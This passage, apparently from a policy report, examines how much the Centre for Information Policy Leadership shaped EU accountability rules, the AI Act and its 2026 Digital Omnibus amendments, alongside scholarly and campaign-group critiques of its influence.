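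Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to evaluate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce the risks to an acceptable level, test the system and update the analysis with evidence from its use. The Act calls this "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the same phrase and requires nearly the same steps of manufacturers. Article 9 doesn't include the general weighing of risks against benefits that CIPL wanted.

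Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. Its first item, "a strategy for regulatory compliance", comes almost word for word from the Medical Device Regulation, as does the duty to include procedures for managing modifications. The last item, "an accountability framework", sounds like CIPL's wording, but in Article 17 it means a document that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The phrase is weak evidence of borrowing from CIPL because so much of the surrounding text comes from elsewhere.

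Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems and deployers, the organisations that use them, to work on their staff's AI literacy. This overlaps with the "training and awareness" element of CIPL's framework. The European Parliament added the article during the negotiations, and training had been a standard part of data protection programmes for years.

Deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs under Article 26. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that use AI to score borrowers, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Most private deployers do not have to do this. In this respect the Act requires less of them than CIPL's framework does, although the GDPR may still require an impact assessment if they process personal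 data.

### AI frameworks outside the EU

There is little evidence that CIPL influenced AI frameworks elsewhere. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in January 2019. CIPL cited the guide in its 2020 report as an example of a risk-based approach and of guidance that leaves room for innovation, but it is not established that Singapore's drafters used CIPL's work.

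The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in May 2019, include accountability. They do not cite CIPL, and the OECD could build on its own accountability principle from 1980.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is closer to CIPL's idea of risk-based regulation than the AI Act is, because organisations that choose to use it assess their own risks and decide how much risk to tolerate. But NIST does not cite CIPL in the framework, and it adapted its definition of risk from an international standard on risk management.

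The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration drew on more than 1,400 public comments for its 2024 report on AI accountability. A citation of one comment would show that officials had read it, but not that it changed their minds. The agency recommended independent audits of high-risk AI, whereas CIPL accepts internal ones.

CIPL's clearest personal link to the drafters of an AI law is in Brazil. It ran a joint project on the country's data protection law with CEDIS, a research centre in Brasília directed by the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. Mendes later served as rapporteur for the commission of jurists that drafted Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024. The project may have given CIPL access to the drafters, but the bill looks more like the EU's approach than CIPL's because it lists prohibited and high-risk uses and gives rights to people whom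 AI affects.

### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. One part amended the AI Act and another would amend the GDPR and related laws. The Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and that part entered into force on 27 July.

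CIPL held a workshop on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and published the results in March 2026 as *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It used arguments familiar from privacy law. For example, it supported a Commission proposal to end the registration of systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk, arguing that such registers created paperwork without much supervision and that the GDPR had abolished a similar duty to notify authorities. CIPL wanted companies to fill in standard self-assessment templates that regulators could audit.

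CIPL's most visible success was on deadlines. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply once technical standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case these were late. CIPL wanted fixed dates because companies need them to plan budgets and engineering work. The legislators agreed and postponed the rules to fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These were the final dates in the Commission's proposal.

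CIPL joined that debate late. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) had called in January for realistic deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE had led industry's calls to simplify the Act since early 2025, according to its *AI omnibus* (2026). CIPL's report is dated 5 March, which left very little time to influence the 27 governments before the Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March (EPRS, 2026).

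CIPL also wanted the rules to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards were completed, and the fixed dates do not guarantee this. According to EPRS, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. For uses in Annex III, companies will have less than 12 months to apply any standard completed after 2 December 2026.

The results on CIPL's other requests varied:

- **Bias testing.** CIPL had asked since 2021 for permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test all AI systems for bias. The Commission proposed to extend the existing permission beyond high-risk systems, and the amended Act has a new Article 4a on the subject. CIPL also wanted companies to be able to keep the data for later tests, because a system's performance can change.
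- **New bans.** CIPL asked for narrow wording that would spare general-purpose image editors. The legislators banned AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, but the final text defines it in more detail than either the Council or the Parliament had. It applies from 2 December 2026.
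- **AI agents.** CIPL opposed a separate legal category for "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. It argued that the definition of an AI system already covers them, and the legislators left that definition unchanged.

The legislators also softened the literacy duty in Article 4, on which CIPL's March report made no recommendation. Organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The changes left the Act's basic method of fixed risk categories in place. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, called them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

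CIPL has meanwhile worked on how companies apply the Act. It launched an EU AI Act Forum in 2025. In May of that year it published advice on AI literacy, and in October it published advice on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. This work could influence compliance programmes and official guidance even where CIPL had no part in the wording of the law.

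### The unfinished changes to the GDPR

The GDPR part of the omnibus is still being negotiated. The Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data and clarifying that developing AI can be a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process data without consent unless people's interests outweigh its own. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, describes both changes in *Digital Omnibus*.

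CIPL's 2020 report suggested that AI training was a good example of processing based on legitimate interests, and CIPL published another paper on the subject in December 2025. The European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for AI training, subject to conditions and a case-by-case assessment. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor therefore saw no need in February 2026 to write this into the law, and they opposed the new definition of personal data.

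The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it wants to keep the current definition of personal data but make AI training easier. Earlier that month, the Parliament had not yet settled its position. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart and that campaign groups saw the AI provision as a blanket permission. The Council and the Parliament must agree on a text before any of these changes can become law.

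## How scholars, journalists and campaign groups judge CIPL's influence

Judgments of CIPL often mix the question of how much it influenced the law with the question of whether accountability protects people. These are separate questions, because CIPL could have had great influence even if its idea was bad. The privacy scholars Charles Raab and Colin Bennett wrote mainly about accountability itself, while journalists at POLITICO and the campaign group LobbyControl were more interested in CIPL's contacts and funders.

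### The Galway Project in histories of accountability

Christopher Docksey and Kenneth Propp distinguish two meanings of accountability in *Government Access to Personal Data and Transnational Interoperability* (2023). In the older meaning, as under the 1995 Directive, a controller is responsible for following the rules. The modern meaning adds a proactive commitment that the organisation can demonstrate. They find this meaning in the OECD Guidelines as revised in 2013, the GDPR, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty and APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules.

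They trace Article 5(2) of the GDPR back to the Directive's rule on responsibility, and consider its label, "accountability", misleading. If they are right, the word's appearance there is poor evidence that CIPL's version of accountability prevailed. But Article 5(2) also added the duty to demonstrate compliance, so the old and new meanings are hard to separate.

In a footnote, Docksey and Propp credit the Galway Project with the "original elements for accountability". The credit is for describing what an accountability programme contains, not for making accountability a legal duty. Even this is generous, because Canadian law already required several of the elements. Docksey comes from the regulators' side, as honorary director-general of the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office sent two people to Galway.

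The two also cite a 2017 book chapter in which Abrams, James Dempsey and Fred Cate argue that police and intelligence agencies could adopt the accountability practices that companies had developed. The chapter shows the idea spreading to a new field, but Abrams had left CIPL four years earlier.

Raab, in *The Meaning of 'Accountability' in the Information Privacy Context*, also starts with the OECD. He writes that accountability became prominent from 2009, and that regulators, businesses and consultants were all developing it. The Galway paper and the Madrid Resolution both appeared that year, so the date doesn't show which had more influence. Raab regards the resolution as an outline and looks to the Accountability Project for the practical detail.

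### Raab's objection

Raab, who is at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that responsibility is only part of accountability. An accountable organisation owes somebody an account of what it has done, and he distinguishes three levels of this obligation:

1. The organisation reports on its actions.
2. Its audience can also question the report and produce a rival account.
3. Sanctions can follow if people agree that the organisation failed to act or gave a poor account.

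He compares this with a company's annual report. Auditors check the finances, but the rest of the report may leave out a labour dispute or the jobs lost when a factory moved. Readers can challenge it only if they have other information and the skill to use it.

The supermarket chain in the earlier example would reach the lowest level by telling customers about its profiling. At the middle level, a consumer group would see enough of the chain's risk assessment to dispute, say, its conclusion that targeted discounts do not harm people in debt. At the highest level, the chain could face a penalty for a misleading assessment.

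Raab finds that the Accountability Project falls short of this standard. He counted the word "demonstrate" 19 times in the 17 substantive pages of the Galway paper and 30 times in the 10 substantive pages of the Paris paper, but found little about what a demonstration consists of. The papers list what an organisation should have, such as policies and trained staff, but not what it should tell people about them or when. A company reports to its shareholders every year, whereas under the Galway paper a controller need only be ready when an authority makes a request.

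The word counts show only emphasis, and Raab's argument depends on his reading of what is missing. He accepts that the Paris paper made some progress. Its section on risk assessment, one of the nine fundamentals, comes closest to what he wants because it calls for openness about the criteria, the decisions and whether they worked.

Raab is also concerned about who receives the organisation's account. Under the project's design, authorities and private accountability agents question the organisation on the public's behalf because the subject is specialised. Raab argues that these bodies owe the public an account too. If an organisation adopts only some of the nine fundamentals, he wants people to be able to challenge both its reasons and the reviewer's decision. He suggests that civil society groups could take part, provided that they are also accountable. All this would take time and money,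 and the project was meant to reduce the regulatory burden, but Raab sees that aim as a reason for more checks.

Regulators' texts have the same gap. Raab points out that the Madrid Resolution requires organisations to demonstrate compliance to individuals and authorities but does not explain what they must show. The Article 29 Working Party began its 2010 opinion by distinguishing accountability from responsibility, but then discussed compliance measures instead. A 2002 Canadian government policy had a section called "Accountability" that assigned tasks to officials without specifying what they had to report, or to whom. If the GDPR has the same weakness, CIPL is not necessarily the source.

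### Accountable for what, and to whom?

Bennett asked this question in an August 2010 article, which Raab quotes at length. Bennett thought that organisations often gave superficial assurances, and he wanted answers to more searching questions about whether they handled complaints effectively, had somebody responsible for privacy and trained their staff.

These questions largely overlap with CIPL's list of elements. Bennett therefore objected less to compliance programmes than to relying on an organisation's own account of them. Like the Galway paper, he proposed independent auditing and other outside checks.

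Bennett also argued that accountability could not replace the EU's test of whether a destination country protects data adequately, and that both were necessary. Docksey and Propp are more critical of the test, which they consider too slow because the European Commission's small team can work on only a handful of draft decisions a year. They want shared norms of accountability to make it easier for democracies to exchange data.

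But they also supply evidence for Bennett's view. They accept that APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, whose guiding principle is accountability, fall short of the EU's basic standards for transfers. They discuss *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice required companies that use standard contracts for transfers to check the law of the destination country. A company can run an excellent programme and still have to hand over data to a foreign intelligence agency.

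### The risk of paperwork

An organisation can write a policy, train its staff and file a risk assessment without changing what it does with personal data. The Working Party recognised this risk in 2010 and asked for audits or other checks to ensure that measures "not only exist on paper". The European Data Protection Board later wrote, in its recommendations on transfers, that controllers must be able to demonstrate their efforts to the people whose data they hold and the general public, as well as to authorities. Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR do not specify an audience. The Board's recommendations do, but they do not specify what the public should receive.

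CIPL's Paris paper partly addresses Raab's concern, since it expects organisations to "report, explain and be answerable for the consequences of decisions". CIPL left the final judgement to public authorities, so the regulator would in effect provide the scepticism that Raab wants from the public.

That works only if regulators are willing to punish as well as investigate. CIPL's press page lists an October 2017 article headlined "Think Tank Says DPAs Should Fine Only Seriously Negligent Conduct". If the headline is accurate, CIPL wanted data protection authorities (DPAs) to use fines, one of their main sanctions, sparingly.

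Docksey and Propp defend accountability on different grounds. Following the legal scholar Christopher Hodges, they argue that respect for privacy depends on an organisation's culture and that enforcement alone is not enough. They consider commitment from top management and an expert privacy officer the most important conditions.

Docksey and Propp use a failure at MI5, the UK's domestic security service, as their example. In January 2023 a UK tribunal found that MI5 had seriously failed to comply with its statutory obligations from late 2014 onwards. Docksey and Propp conclude that safeguards need committed managers, and that outside oversight has to be available when the safeguards fail. A sceptic could reasonably put more weight on how many years passed before the tribunal's finding.

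No one knows how often programmes are written but not put into practice. Raab writes that only "informed guesswork" is possible about whether such privacy measures have improved protection, because the results are hard to quantify.

The Commission recently proposed ending public registration under the EU's AI Act for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. CIPL agreed, preferring templates that regulators could audit. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) that companies would then be judging their own systems without public oversight. Regulators can check a template, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant may never learn that it exists. Raab's argument supports keeping the register, as long as the entries contain enough detail for outsiders to challenge them.

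### Access to regulators and staff moves

POLITICO included Bellamy among the "rulemakers" on its first "Tech 28" list in 2021. Hunton Andrews Kurth had an interest in publicising the profile and its mention of her access to regulators, but *Privacy pros included in Politico's Tech 28 rankings*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, confirms the listing. The same category included Apple's chief privacy officer, Jane Horvath, and Bruno Gencarelli, who was in charge of international data flows at the European Commission.

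The list is good evidence of Bellamy's reputation in 2021, but it provides very little evidence about 2009 to 2012, when regulators and the Commission drafted the accountability duty.

Several people have moved from regulators to CIPL or Hunton. Thomas had been UK Information Commissioner before he advised Hunton. Markus Heyder, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, joined CIPL in March 2014. In July 2025 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025) announced that Stephen Almond, then executive director of regulatory risk at the UK Information Commissioner's Office, would join in September as vice president of policy and consulting. His new job would include leading CIPL's consulting work for public bodies and companies.

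Recruits like these know how regulators reach decisions and whom to call. That could help CIPL influence guidance and enforcement, but the appointments are weak evidence that it influenced legislation. Heyder arrived while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, but came from an American agency that had no vote on it. CIPL announced Almond's appointment after the EU had adopted both the GDPR and the AI Act. Thomas's role is more relevant because he guided CIPL's 2011 proposals for the GDPR, although the Working Party had already drafted an accountability article by then.

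### Campaign groups

*The Lobby Network* (2021), by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, criticises CIPL's links with technology companies. CIPL listed nine of the top ten digital companies as members or project participants. Google, Amazon and Facebook declared the link in the EU's lobby register, but Apple, Microsoft, Huawei, IBM, Qualcomm and Vodafone did not, although CIPL had published their names.

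This complaint is about transparency and does not directly address who shaped the accountability duty. CIPL also gets little attention in the chapter on think tanks, which deals mostly with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two later EU laws on online platforms. The chapter's table of 14 think tanks and other groups with industry ties does not include CIPL.

LobbyControl also argues more generally that think tanks funded by technology companies make the companies' positions look like impartial scholarship and give lobbyists access to officials. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, similarly describes an "echo chamber" of associations, consultancies and think tanks that makes support for large technology companies look broader than it is.

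LobbyControl wants officials to stay away from events that exclude the public or use the Chatham House Rule, which would rule out CIPL's roundtables. It also recognises that funding does not determine every conclusion. It called a study by the Centre on Regulation in Europe "rather balanced", even though eight of the ten companies had links to that think tank. However, it warned that funding can affect a think tank's work over time.

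In a 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with lobbying papers from companies and trade associations. The two groups did not mention CIPL, although it shared several of the positions they criticised. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA Europe wanted the AI Act's high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards or guidance appeared, and both wanted the law to support legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Google wanted permission to use sensitive data to test all AI systems for bias.

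CIPL sometimes made these requests earlier, but much of the industry shared them, so the Commission could have taken them from many places. The analysis cannot show which lobbyist persuaded the Commission, because similar wording proves only that a request and a proposal agree. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves concluded that insurers had probably mattered more than technology companies.

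CIPL could have influenced the omnibus despite being absent from the analysis. The two groups were looking at companies and trade associations, and comparing lobbying papers would miss anything CIPL achieved in private meetings. But both groups had known about CIPL since at least 2021, and they explained the omnibus without referring to it.
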